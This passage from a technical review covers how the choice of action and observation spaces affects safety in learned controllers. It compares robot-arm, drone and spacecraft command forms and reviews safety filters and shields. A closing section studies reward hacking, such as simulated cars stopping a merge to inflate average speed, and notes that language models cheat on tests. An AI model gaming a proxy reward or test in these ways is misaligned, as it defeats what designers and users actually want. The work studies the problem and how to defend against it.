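
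Whether hand or joint commands worked better depended more on the circumstances. A camera image shows where the hand is relative to the cup, so hand commands are easier to learn from it. But the layer below must then calculate joint angles from hand positions, which becomes unreliable in some poses, such as when the arm is nearly straight. Joint commands avoid this calculation, but the policy has to learn the arm's geometry, which takes more data or a more capable model. Among regression policies that predicted changes, hand commands scored 76 against 70 for joint commands with 100 demonstrations per task, but joint commands scored 91 against 90 with 500. Among flow-matching policies, joint commands scored higher throughout this range.

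Hand commands did relatively better when Feng and colleagues trained across two different arms or adapted a large pretrained policy. "Two centimetres to the left" means much the same on any arm, but the joint angles that achieve it differ between arms.

These scores are a poor measure of harm, since a robot that bangs the cup on the table before lifting it still earns full marks. For safety, the forms differ more usefully in which limits they make easy to set. Clipping an absolute command keeps the target inside a chosen region, but the target can still jump across it in a single step. Clipping a change prevents such jumps, though many small changes can still add up to take the hand anywhere. The forestry crane's formula does both by limiting each increment and then clipping the resulting target.

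### How errors accumulate

Policies like these usually predict a sequence of k actions from one observation, a technique called action chunking. If the actions are changes in position, the designers must choose whether to measure each change from the position predicted just before it (step-wise) or from the robot's position at the start of the sequence (chunk-wise).

If every predicted change is one millimetre too long, chunk-wise changes put each of the 16 positions off by one millimetre. With step-wise changes, the errors accumulate, so the positions are off by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 16 millimetres. If we measure the size of a list of errors by the square root of the sum of their squares, the prediction errors have size 4 and the step-wise position errors have size 38.7, nearly ten times as much.

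Feng and colleagues derive the worst case as follows:

1. Write the k prediction errors as a list ε. The position errors are then Lε, where L is a square matrix with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it, so that it adds up the errors so far.
2. The inverse of L takes the difference between each entry and the one before. The most that L can enlarge a list is one divided by the smallest factor by which this inverse can scale one.
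3. A standard result for matrices of this kind gives that smallest factor as 2 · sin(π/(4k + 2)).
4. The worst-case enlargement is therefore 1/(2 · sin(π/(4k + 2))). For small angles the sine is close to the angle itself, so this is approximately (2k + 1)/π.

When a controller predicts k step-wise changes in position, the error in each change carries into every later position. In the worst case, this multiplies the overall error by a factor of about 10.5 for k = 16 and 38.5 for k = 60. For chunk-wise changes and absolute positions, the factor is 1 at any length, because no error passes into the next position. The worst case requires errors that mostly point the same way. If the 16 errors were independent, with random signs, the factor would typically be about 2.9. In trials on a real arm, chunk-wise changes scored at least 10% higher on average than step-wise ones.

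A long sequence can still be unsafe when every change starts from the same point, because the policy chooses the whole sequence from a single observation and the arm carries it out without using newer ones. For their main comparison, Feng and colleagues executed 30 steps at a time for changes and 60 for absolute positions, because these lengths gave the best results. At 30 steps a second, these sequences last one and two seconds. An arm moving at 20 centimetres a second covers 20 or 40 centimetres in that time, and if someone reaches across the table just after the camera takes its image, the policy cannot respond until the next sequence. A designer who picks the sequence length by progress score alone may therefore end up with a robot that reacts too late to people, and only a faster layer with its own sensors could make up for this.

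### From simulation to a real robot

In *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning*, Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues (2023) trained over 250 reinforcement learning agents in simulation, across 13 action spaces, to reach for points and push a wooden box. They then ran the best three agents for each action space and task on a real arm with seven joints. The policies issued 60 commands a second, and the lower-level controller recalculated the torques 1,000 times a second on the real arm.

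The researchers also calculated how often each policy's commands would exceed the robot's limits on quantities such as acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). A change can be added either to the robot's measured position or speed, or to the previous target. The results below are for pushing.

| Command | Success in simulation | Success on real arm | Steps that break a limit |
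|---|---|---|---|
| Joint torque | 40% | not run | 89% |
| Joint position | 87% | 4% | 100% |
| Joint position, change from measured | 99% | 48% | 98% |
| Joint position, change from last target | 90% | 36% | 3% |
| Joint speed | 97% | 90% | 66% |
| Joint speed, change from last target | 100% | 96% | 55% |
| Hand position | 100% | 57% | 92% |
| Hand speed | 99% | 73% | 93% |
| Hand speed, change from last target | 86% | 74% | 6% |

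Success in simulation did not reliably predict success on the real arm. Policies that commanded absolute joint positions did worst. They reached every point in simulation but only 6% of them in reality, and they did no better at pushing. An absolute command can move a joint's target from one end of its range to the other in a sixtieth of a second, which is faster than any arm can follow. The simulated arm and the real one then lag behind their targets in different ways, so the real arm moves in ways the policy never encountered in training. Speed commands leave a smaller gap between target and movement, and policies that commanded joint speeds transferred best in both tasks.

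Torque commands failed for a different reason. No feedback loop outside the policy corrects them, so the movement depends entirely on the physics of the arm, which the simulator models imperfectly. When Aljalbout and colleagues replayed the real arm's torque commands in the simulator, the joints ended up on average 0.52 radians (30 degrees) from their real positions, compared with 0.03 radians (under 2 degrees) for joint-speed commands. The torque policies for pushing were so jerky and aggressive that the researchers never found one they could run without risking damage to the robot. Adding penalties and raising the command rate did not help.

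Transfer matters for safety because a collision test in the simulator is more informative when the simulated arm moves almost exactly like the real one. But a controller that transfers well can still issue commands that break the robot's limits, and its success rate won't show this. Controllers that set absolute joint speeds succeeded in 90% of real pushing trials, yet two thirds of their steps would have broken a limit without the filter and rate limiter that smoothed the commands before they reached the motors. Controllers that changed the hand's speed relative to the last target succeeded in 74% of trials, and only 6% of their steps broke a limit.

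The researchers tried to train with the rate limiter switched on in the simulator too, but learning deteriorated severely. The limiter's output depends on earlier commands, which the policy did not observe. This safety device therefore caused aliasing, meaning that the same action could have different effects in situations that looked the same to the policy.

Smooth movement can also conflict with gentle contact. Suppose a policy changes the hand's target position by five millimetres per step, the stiffness is again 1,000 newtons per metre, and a wall blocks the hand. If each change starts from the measured position, the target is never more than five millimetres inside the wall, and the hand presses with at most 5 newtons once it is at rest. If each change starts from the last target, the force grows by 5 newtons per step and reaches 100 newtons after 20 steps, a third of a second at 60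 commands a second. For joint positions, this second form was the one that almost never broke the limits on acceleration and jerk. A designer who uses it near people therefore needs a separate limit on the distance between the target and the arm's measured position.

### The same question for drones

Drone researchers had compared levels of command a year earlier. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight*, trained policies in simulation to follow more than 600 flight paths. All the policies received the same observations and put out four numbers, but the numbers meant different things:

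- The thrust of each rotor, with no layer below to correct it.
- The total thrust and the rates at which the drone should turn about its three axes. A simple controller adjusts the rotors, using only the drone's motion sensor.
- The drone's velocity and the rate at which it should turn left or right. A full flight controller works out everything else, and needs an accurate estimate of the drone's state to do so.

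Policies that commanded total thrust and turning rates coped better with a change in the drone's dynamics than policies that commanded single rotors, and flew with much more agility than policies that commanded velocity. One such policy flew a real drone at over 45 kilometres an hour. Professional human pilots also prefer to command thrust and turning rates. In the newer benchmark *AirGym* (2025), these commands worked well in all five tasks, which ranged from hovering to avoiding moving obstacles, although the best level of command varied between tasks.

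Velocity commands made the drone less agile, but they have a safety advantage because designers can cap the drone's speed by capping the command. A cap on thrust does not do this, because a drone can keep accelerating under moderate thrust until air resistance stops it from speeding up. The speed cap does rely on the flight controller's estimate of the drone's speed, so if that estimate is too low, the drone can exceed the cap.

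### How the available choices set a default

An untrained policy acts roughly at random, so the list of actions affects what it tries first. Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls*, studied this with 480 simulated spacecraft agents. Each agent chose a thrust along three axes, either from a fixed list or from a continuous range. With three choices per axis (full thrust one way, none, full thrust the other way), a random action has a 1 in 27 chance of using no thrust. With 101 choices per axis, the chance is about one in a million, and with a continuous range it is practically zero.

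In one task the agents flew around another spacecraft to inspect 99 points on its surface, and in the other they docked with it. The table gives results for a maximum thrust of one newton. Fuel use is the total change in speed that the thrusters produced, in metres per second.

| Choices per axis | Inspection: fuel | Inspection: all points seen | Docking: fuel | Docking: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
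| 3 | 7.2 | 47% | 9.6 | 0% |
| 21 | 4.8 | 38% | 269.7 | 80% |
| 101 | 15.2 | 18% | 293.4 | 100% |
| Continuous | 13.0 | 45% | 13.2 | 57% |

In the inspection task, making "no thrust" easier to select cut fuel use by almost half when agents had three choices of thrust and by more when they had 21. The researchers conclude that this effect is general, but their docking results are less favourable. Agents with three choices used little fuel because they mostly drifted, and they never docked. Agents with many choices docked, but they kept switching between thrusts to correct their course and used over 20 times as much fuel as agents with continuous actions. Agents given large thrusts for the approach and very small ones for the last few metres had a 100% success rate and used 43 metres per second of fuel.

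The docking agents with three choices also almost never broke the approach speed limit, so they look careful if judged only by fuel use and speeding. A default of doing nothing can therefore improve a controller's safety score simply because the controller no longer does its job.

Whether doing nothing is safe depends on the machine. A robot arm that receives no new target holds still. A spacecraft without thrust keeps drifting, possibly towards the other spacecraft, and a drone without thrust falls. Designers who want a safe default need an action that leads to a safe state. In the docking task, this might be a thrust away from the other craft.

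Longer lists of actions also make learning harder. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) introduces a set of tasks in the shooting game Doom in which agents earn reward and incur costs for unsafe behaviour, such as falling or hitting bystanders. Agents could have either a short list of 6 to 54 actions, depending on the task, or the game's full set of 864 button combinations and two continuous aiming controls. The full set allows better play in principle, since an agent can sidestep instead of turning, walking and turning back.

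Agents with the full set of actions earned less reward. Their average reward dropped from 147 to 41 in a task of climbing down into a cave without long falls, and from 42 to 26 in a task of collecting items above lava. They still kept to the safety budget. By contrast, in earlier Doom experiments by Kanervisto and colleagues, additional buttons helped in the harder scenarios, but those experiments used different button sets and had no safety budget.

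The unchanged safety costs do not show that the additional actions were harmless. Tomilin and colleagues used a training method that raises the penalty for unsafe behaviour whenever the average cost exceeds the budget, which pushes costs towards the same level in both action spaces. The larger action space made it harder to earn reward within that level. The comparison does not measure how much harm agents would do with the additional actions if nothing enforced a budget.

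### Counting collisions and contact forces

A few experiments measured physical harm more directly. *PAC-ACT* (2026) recorded the contact forces of a policy of the same regression type that Feng and colleagues used. In a contour-following task, its median peak force was 105.4 newtons, well above a safety threshold of 60. The policy received camera images and joint readings but no measurement of how hard it was pressing. Further training with reinforcement learning and a penalty for excessive force reduced the median to 20.74 newtons. Force depended on the training objective as well as the form of the commands, and a success rate would not have shown either effect.

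The form of the commands can also affect energy use and safety. *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes an earlier simulated comparison in which robot arms followed paths, opened doors and wiped surfaces. Impedance control of the hand did well across these tasks on measures that included both.

In *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots*, Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues (2020) varied how many numbers a policy controlled in a simulated task of fitting a peg into a hole. The policies moved the robot's hand and adjusted the settings of a conventional force controller, such as its stiffness. The researchers counted a collision whenever the contact force exceeded a set maximum. With one type of force controller, policies that controlled 9, 14, 19 and 24 numbers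 caused an average of 187, 121, 183 and 219 collisions per training session. With another type, policies with 8 numbers caused 326, two versions with 13 caused 300 and 350, and those with 18 caused 451.

The largest action space had the most collisions in both groups, but the smallest did not have the fewest. The policies with very few settings could not adapt the force controller well enough to the task. When the reward did not penalise collisions, every policy collided more often, and the largest action space was no longer the worst in either group. The effect of the action space on collisions therefore depended on the reward.

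The researchers then trained the best policy of each type on a real robot, in two sessions per task. In simulation, the first type had caused fewer collisions than the second (121 against 300). On the real robot it caused more, averaging 45 against 34 when fitting a ring onto a bolt, and 26 against 4 when fitting a peg into a pulley. A separate safety layer blocked any command that would have made a joint turn too fast, but it could respond to excessive force only after contact, by ending the attempt.

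## How are unsafe actions put out of reach, and what is guaranteed?

Designers can put unsafe actions out of reach with a fixed limit or a safety filter. A fixed limit applies in every state. A safety filter is a program that checks each action against the current state and blocks or changes it if it is unsafe. A filter can guarantee that the system never enters a forbidden state, but only if its model of the system is correct, disturbances stay within known bounds, and the measurements reveal every relevant hazard.

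### Fixed limits

A designer can set a fixed limit by leaving an action out of the action space or by capping the controller's authority, as Boeing did in the 737 MAX's flight software after two crashes. A simple fixed limit needs no sensors, so a faulty reading cannot disable it. But it has to be strict enough for the most dangerous state the system can reach. Suppose a car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and an obstacle can appear 10 metres ahead. A fixed speed limit could then be no higher than √(2 · 8 · 10) ≈ 12.6 metres per second (about 45 kilometres an hour), even on an empty motorway. A limit based on the distance to the nearest obstacle would let the car go faster on a clear road, but the car's safety would then depend on detecting obstacles.

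A fixed limit need not reduce performance much. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, limited the total power that a simulated two-legged robot could use across its six joints, as if its battery could supply no more. More than 92% of the possible commands exceeded this limit. When exceeding it ended the run, the policy learned nothing useful and scored about 1. When they built the limit into the action space, so that no command could exceed it, the best policies averaged 1,942. Policies trained with no limit did only slightly better, and almost all of their commands exceeded it.

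### What makes an action safe?

A filter must block actions that make a later crash unavoidable, as well as those that cause one immediately. Suppose the same car is travelling at 20 metres a second, 30 metres from a wall, and its controller chooses an action every half second. If the car holds its speed for one step, it will be 20 metres from the wall but need 20²/(2 · 8) = 25 metres to stop, so it will crash whatever the controller does next. A filter that checked only for a collision in the next half second would not intervene until the car was 10 metres away. Even with full braking from there, the car would hit the wall at about 15 metres a second.

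An action is therefore safe only if some safe continuation remains afterwards, whatever happens. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, express this using Ω, the largest set of states from which a controller can avoid failure for ever. The safe actions in a state s are

A_safe(s) = {a : every state that can follow action a in s lies in Ω}.

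For the car, Ω contains the states in which the distance to the wall is at least v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b is the maximum braking deceleration. When the car is 30 metres from the wall, holding its speed takes it out of Ω and is therefore unsafe, while braking is safe.

Few systems have such a simple formula. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reports that one general method of calculating the safe states becomes infeasible with more than four state variables. Designers usually use a smaller set known to lie within Ω. The filter then never accepts an unsafe action, but it may reject some safe ones.

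### Masking

Action masking removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses. A policy with a list of actions typically gives each one a score and chooses it with a probability proportional to e^score. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first action is unsafe, the mask sets its probability to zero and divides the other two by their sum, which gives 0.73 and 0.27. In symbols,

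π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) · π(a | s) / Σ π(a′ | s),

where π is the original policy, φ is 1 for a safe action and 0 for an unsafe one, and the sum runs over the safe actions.

The filter checks every action on the list at every step, so longer lists take more computing time. The training algorithm also has to apply the mask. Many algorithms estimate a state's value from the best action available in it, and would overrate a dangerous state if they counted an action the mask blocks there.

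A filter cannot check continuous actions one by one, so Stolz and colleagues instead squeeze the whole action space into its safe part. One of their methods, the ray mask, converts the policy's output a into

c + (d_safe / d_all) · (a − c).

Here c is the centre of the safe set, and d_safe and d_all are the distances from c, in the direction of a, to the edge of the safe set and to the edge of the whole action space. Suppose steering runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and only −0.2 to 0.6 is safe at the moment, so c is 0.2. Full right then becomes 0.6, and full left becomes −0.2. Straight ahead (0) becomes 0.13, even though 0 was already safe. The policy can still reach every safe action, but the same output turns the car by different amounts in different states. If the policy's observations don't show what determines the safe range, this is another case of aliasing.

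The ray mask also requires the safe set to be in one piece. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends it to star-shaped sets, in which a straight line from the centre to any point in the set stays inside the set. This still excludes the common case of an obstacle straight ahead, where the safe directions lie to its left and right. *Dynamic interval restrictions on action spaces in deep reinforcement learning* (Grams, 2023) compares methods on such split action spaces. For policies trained without obstacles, the only effective method was masking a list of separate directions. When the restrictions were present in training, the best method depended on the task.

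### Projection

Action projection changes an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, derive a short formula for the case of one linear constraint. Let c be the present value of some quantity that must not exceed a limit C, such as a temperature. Let g be a list of numbers that describes how much each part of the action raises this quantity over the next step. An action a is then allowed if c + g · a ≤ C, where g · a multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The correction works as follows:

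1. If the proposed action a meets the constraint, leave it alone.
2. Otherwise, the nearest allowed action a* lies on the boundary, where c + g · a* = C. The shortest way to the boundary is at right angles to it, which is the direction of g, so a* = a − λg for some number λ.
3. Substituting this into the boundary condition gives c + g · a − λ(g · g) = C, so λ = (c + g · a − C) / (g · g).

For example, suppose a room is 0.5 degrees above its target temperature and the limit is 2 degrees above. The policy proposes turning down two cooling units, one by 1 step and the other by 0.5, so a = (1, 0.5). Each step warms the room by 2 degrees for the first unit and 1 degree for the second, so g = (2, 1). The room would end up 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 degrees above target, which is 1 degree over the limit. Dividing this excess by g · g = 5 gives λ = 0.2, so the corrected action is (1, 0.5) − 0.2 · (2, 1) = (0.6,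 0.3), which brings the room exactly to its limit.

The formula assumes that at most one constraint needs correcting at a time. Suppose the two parts of an action may not exceed 0.5 and 0.6, and the policy proposes (1, 1). The formula corrects only the larger excess and returns (0.5, 1), which is still forbidden. Dalal and colleagues report that corners, where two constraints meet, caused no problems in their simulated tasks, in which an object had to keep away from the edges of a region. A solver that handles several constraints at once avoids the problem but takes longer.

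Their method needs no hand-written model because they trained a neural network to predict g, using 1,000 runs of random actions per task. The policy then broke no constraint during its own training. But the model predicts only one step ahead, so the method suits systems in which one or a few steps are enough to correct a problem. Dalal and colleagues also left a small margin before each boundary because a moving object cannot stop at once. For a fast car, the constraint would have to include the stopping distance.

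A control barrier function includes such foresight. It is a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and designers choose it so that some action can always keep it from falling too fast. In the version used by Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, an action is allowed only if

h(next state) ≥ ρ · h(present state), with ρ between 0 and 1.

If h is a slow robot's distance from a wall and ρ is 0.9, a robot one metre away is allowed to move at most 10 centimetres closer in this step and, if it moves that far, 9 in the next, so it slows down and never reaches the wall. Finding a suitable h can be hard, especially when obstacles move.

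### Replacement

Action replacement discards an unsafe action and substitutes another. The substitute can be a random choice from the safe actions, or it can come from a fallback controller that engineers have verified, such as one that brakes as hard as possible or stops and asks a person. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, describe a filter of this kind for a pendulum that has to stay upright. At each step, the filter does the following:

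1. It simulates the proposed action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the fallback controller for up to 100 more steps.
3. If every simulated state is safe, it executes the proposed action. Otherwise, it executes the fallback's action at once.

Suppose a car's fallback is full braking, and the car starts where full braking would stop it in time. The filter accepts an action only if full braking would still stop the car in time afterwards. If the filter rejects an action, full braking is still safe, because the previous check confirmed it. The fallback is therefore always available, and the filter never has to calculate the full set of safe actions.

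### Which method works best?

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that moves in a vertical plane. They trained each of five learning algorithms ten times. No filtered policy broke a safety constraint, but the unfiltered policies still did after their performance had levelled off. The method that replaces unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the most reward on average on the quadrotor and intervened least often.

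Projection moves unsafe actions to the edge of the safe set, which often leaves few safe actions in the next step. Small numerical errors can then leave the solver with no solution, so projection also needs a fallback.

Results also depended on what the policy learned from an intervention. The training algorithm can record either the action the policy proposed or the one the filter executed, and it can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the two differ. Recording the proposed action with a penalty worked best for both replacement and projection, and policies trained this way earned more reward than the average unfiltered policy. Learning from the executed action helped with projection but made replacement worse.

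This ranking partly reflects how well each method was implemented. Krasowski and colleagues could mask continuous actions only within a box centred in the action space, which ruled out many safe actions. The newer masks of Stolz and colleagues adapt to more complicated shapes. When the task was to reach a goal behind an obstacle, the ray mask scored −20 and another of their masks scored 19, compared with −60 for random replacement and −71 for no filter. On two quadrotor tasks, masking and replacement performed about equally well. On the walking robot with the power limit, replacement scored 235 and the ray mask scored 1,942. For a new task, a verified fallback with a penalty is a sensible first choice because it is simple, and masking is worth the extra work if the safe set is easy to calculate.

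### Building the action space from the constraints

A designer can also define the actions so that every one of them respects the constraints. The best-known method of this kind, ATACOM, lets the policy choose only movements along a surface on which all constraints hold. Suppose a robot's position x must not exceed 1. We can add an artificial variable μ and require that

x + ½μ² = 1.

The square is never negative, so x cannot exceed 1 anywhere on this curve. The policy chooses how fast to move along the curve, and the software converts that speed into robot movement. Half a metre from the limit, μ is 1, and moving along the curve at speed 1 changes x at a speed of about 0.71. Two centimetres from the limit, μ is 0.2 and the speed of x falls to about 0.20, and at the limit it is zero. The policy can therefore try any action during training without pushing the robot past the limit.

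In practice the robot drifts off the surface, because the software issues commands at intervals and the model is never exact. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a correction term that pulls the system back whenever it violates a constraint. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) adapts ATACOM to mobile robots and robot arms, and separates the parts of the state that the robot controls from those it does not, such as a person's position. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024), which applies the method to a real robot playing air hockey, proves a weaker guarantee when there are disturbances, namely that violations stay within a bound, not that they never occur.

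Another approach lets the policy choose only small deviations from the commands of a controller that already behaves safely. Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2022) do this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*. They add random deviations and test the result to find out how large the deviations may be. If N random test runs are all safe, then with confidence at least 1 − (1 − ε)^N, a new run drawn in the same way is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. For example, 459 safe runs give 99% confidence that at least 99% of such runs are safe.

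This test requires a way to run the system but no model of how it moves, and its result applies only to random deviations. A trained policy chooses its deviations to gain reward, so it may make the same rare and risky one at every step. The researchers therefore repeat the test on the trained policy, and only this second test supports a claim about the controller in use.

### What a guarantee rests on

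All hard guarantees depend on the model behind the filter. Suppose the model has the car braking at 8 metres per second squared, but the car manages only 4 on a wet road. At 20 metres a second, the filter lets the car get as close as 25 metres to the wall before braking, because that is the stopping distance under the model. The car then hits the wall at about 14 metres a second.

The model must allow for everything that can really happen, but it doesn't have to be exact. If the designers know that full braking always slows the car by at least 4 m/s², they can build the filter on that figure. The car then keeps a distance of 50 metres at 20 metres a second, even on a dry road where 25 would be enough. If the distance sensor can be wrong by up to 2 metres, the filter has to keep 52. Wider bounds make the guarantee more reliable but allow the car fewer actions, until the only provably safe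 one is to stay parked. For disturbances with no upper bound, a hard guarantee is generally impossible.

A state-dependent limit is less reliable than a fixed one under distribution shift, because it holds only if the filter's model and sensors cover the new situation.

The definition of safety can also be narrower than it sounds. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often exclude accidents that others cause and the controller could not have prevented. A car that is "provably safe" in this sense can still be in a collision if someone else is at fault.

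### When the filter cannot observe everything

A filter is a controller with its own observation space, so aliasing affects it too. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) presents filters, called shields, for agents that cannot observe the full state. The shield keeps a list of all the states the system could be in, given the observations and actions so far. After each step, it updates the list to the states that could follow from the previous ones and are consistent with the new observation. It allows an action only if the agent can still avoid every forbidden state and reach its goal, whichever listed state is the true one.

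The robot arm without a hand detector can't rule out a hand beside the cup, so that possibility always stays on the list and the shield always blocks the arm from reaching. This prevents the injury, but the arm still can't detect whether a hand is there.

Sometimes the agent can get the information by acting. In one of Carr and colleagues' tasks, an agent has to get past a faster robot. It can see the robot only at close range, but it can use a turn to scan the whole map. In one run, the shield blocked two of the agent's moves because the robot might have been nearby. The agent scanned instead, which shortened the list of possible states. Shortening that list can make blocked actions available again.

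The shield requires a model of which transitions between states are possible, but not of how likely they are. If the shield only has to avoid forbidden states, the model may include transitions that never occur, as long as it includes all those that do. Across six tasks, agents with a shield never broke the safety rule, while agents without one still broke it after training, even when they received the list of possible states as an additional observation.

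Making the agents safe did not make them good at their tasks. In the task with the faster robot, an agent choosing at random among the actions the shield allowed reached its goal only 8% of the time, compared with about 1% without a shield. The tasks were also small grids, the largest with a few thousand states, whereas a camera-equipped robot in a workshop has far too many states to list.

### Does the policy come to depend on the filter?

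A common objection is that a policy trained behind a filter never experiences the consequences of its mistakes, so it may never learn to avoid them. To test this, Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents on the pendulum and on docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions, then evaluated each agent with and without its filter. In the docking tasks, the filter enforced speed limits that became stricter near the target. The table shows how often agents docked successfully after training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and a filter that simulates its fallback controller.

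| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Some agents clearly depended on the filter, and penalizing them when it intervened reduced this dependence but didn't always remove it. Whether an agent became dependent also varied with the random seed. On the pendulum, agents trained with this kind of filter did equally well without it, unless they had learned from the filter's corrected actions instead of their own. Those agents kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps with the filter, but for an average of only 65 without it.

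An agent can depend on a filter to stay safe even when its success rate is nearly the same without it. Agents trained without a penalty, using a different filter based on a safe set calculated in advance, docked in two dimensions 85% of the time with the filter on and 83% with it off. But with the filter off, they broke a speed limit in about 155 of 230 steps, compared with about 1 of 703 for agents trained with a penalty.

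Carr and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed the shield after 1,000 training episodes. The numbers below are violation counts averaged over the six tasks.

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The shield was removed gradually by applying it with a probability that fell from one to zero, so the agents began to experience the consequences of unsafe actions while still partly protected. A few violations remained even then, so a designer who cannot accept any has to keep the shield.

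If the filter stays on, a controller's dependence on it need not reduce performance. Oh and colleagues prove this for a perfect filter, which changes every unsafe action into a safe one and leaves every safe action alone. Any safe policy passes through the filter unchanged, so the best filtered policy is at least as good as the best safe policy. It also cannot be better, because the machine carries out only safe actions, whatever the filtered policy proposes. An algorithm that finds the best policy for the filtered system has therefore found the best safe behaviour.

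The proof assumes that the filter's response depends only on the current state and the proposed action, and that the policy can observe that state. The rate limiter that disrupted training in Aljalbout and colleagues' robot-arm experiments did not meet this condition. Real filters are also rarely perfect. *FAITH* (2026) includes a similar result for a perfect filter, but it uses a trained network that only approximates one, so the result guarantees nothing about the controller in use.

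Engineers disagree about whether to keep the filter in operation after training with it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in both, so that the policy learns tactics that avoid unnecessary interventions. Yang and colleagues filter actions only in the simulator, because a humanoid robot has little computing time to spare and its sensors are noisy. They also add a reward for staying away from the edge of the safe set. Their robot avoided obstacles and climbed real stairs without a filter. The evidence for its safety is a set of successful trials, whereas a filter in operation comes with a proof of safety that applies as long as its assumptions hold.

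Hamilton and colleagues found that the most reliable way to train an agent for use without a filter was to train it without one and penalize violations. Such an agent learns by breaking the rules, so this method is suitable only in a simulator. For training on a real machine, they recommend using a filter and penalizing the agent whenever the filter intervenes.

### Data-centre cooling

Dalal and colleagues give data-centre cooling as an application of their method, because temperatures and pressures must stay below set limits and respond smoothly to changes in the controls. In 2018, Google and DeepMind announced that a learned system was directly controlling the cooling in several of Google's data centres, after earlier versions had only advised the operators. Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors, predicts how much energy different combinations of actions would use,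 and chooses the one predicted to use the least energy while meeting its safety constraints. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen actions against a separate set of constraints before carrying them out. If the learned system fails or an operator switches it off, the cooling returns to conventional rules.

The design combines a restricted choice of actions with an independent check and a fallback. Google also kept the system within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, giving up some energy savings for reliability. In 2022, DeepMind and Google reported that a reinforcement learning system reduced energy use by about 9% and 13% in trials at two other facilities.

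This approach suits cooling well because a large building warms up slowly, which usually gives the fallback time to act after the learned system makes a mistake. A drone's fallback may have only a fraction of a second, so its filter has to reject a dangerous action before the drone carries it out.

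## Do smaller spaces reduce the exploitation of flawed rewards and tests?

Smaller observation and action spaces reduce the exploitation of a flawed reward or test when they remove something the exploit needs, such as permission to edit the test. But a controller can often exploit the same flaw with the inputs and actions it has left. Sometimes a larger space works better. For example, some language models cheated far less when researchers gave them an extra action, which was to stop and ask for a person.

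### The car that never merges

In reward hacking, a policy earns a high proxy reward, which is the one used in training, while doing badly on the true reward, which measures what the designers want. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) demonstrates this with simulated cars joining a highway from a ramp. The policy controls a few of the cars, and a model of human drivers controls the rest. The true reward favours short commutes, but the proxy uses average speed. Policies with small neural networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped a car on the ramp, so the highway traffic never had to slow down.

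Suppose 20 cars drive at 30 metres a second while a 21st waits on the ramp, and all 21 drive at 25 if it merges. The average speed is higher without the merge, at 28.6 metres a second. But on a three-kilometre trip, merging gives every car a commute of 120 seconds. Without the merge, 20 cars take 100 seconds and the last is still waiting when the simulation ends. If it ends after 1,000 seconds, the average commute is at least 143 seconds.

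Pan and colleagues built nine flawed rewards across four simulations and checked whether the true reward fell as policies became more capable.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes |
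| Pandemic policy | Too little weight on health | No |
| Pandemic policy | Political cost left out | Yes |
| Riverraid (a flying game) | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Yes |

In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size, so tests on smaller networks would have given little warning. The proxy and the true reward were also strongly correlated in most cases, so a strong correlation is weak evidence that a proxy is safe.

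### Finer actions and better observations

Pan and colleagues mostly varied the size of the network. They changed the action space in one simulation and the observations in another, to check that their results didn't depend on network size alone.

The traffic simulation rounded every acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 1, 0.4 becomes 0 and 0.6 becomes 1. As the step got smaller, which gave the policy finer control, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell.

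In the pandemic simulation, the policy tightens, loosens or maintains the social distancing rules each day. It observes test results but not the true number of infections. When the researchers improved its observations by increasing the rate of random testing, the policy earned a similar proxy reward, but its true reward, which also counts political cost, fell slightly. In both experiments, a designer who monitored only the proxy reward would have seen almost no sign of a problem.

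These results favour smaller spaces, but each comes from a single environment. Coarser control also doesn't rule out the exploit on the ramp, since a car that can only brake hard can still stop. The rounding probably changed which policy the controller learned without making the harmful one impossible.

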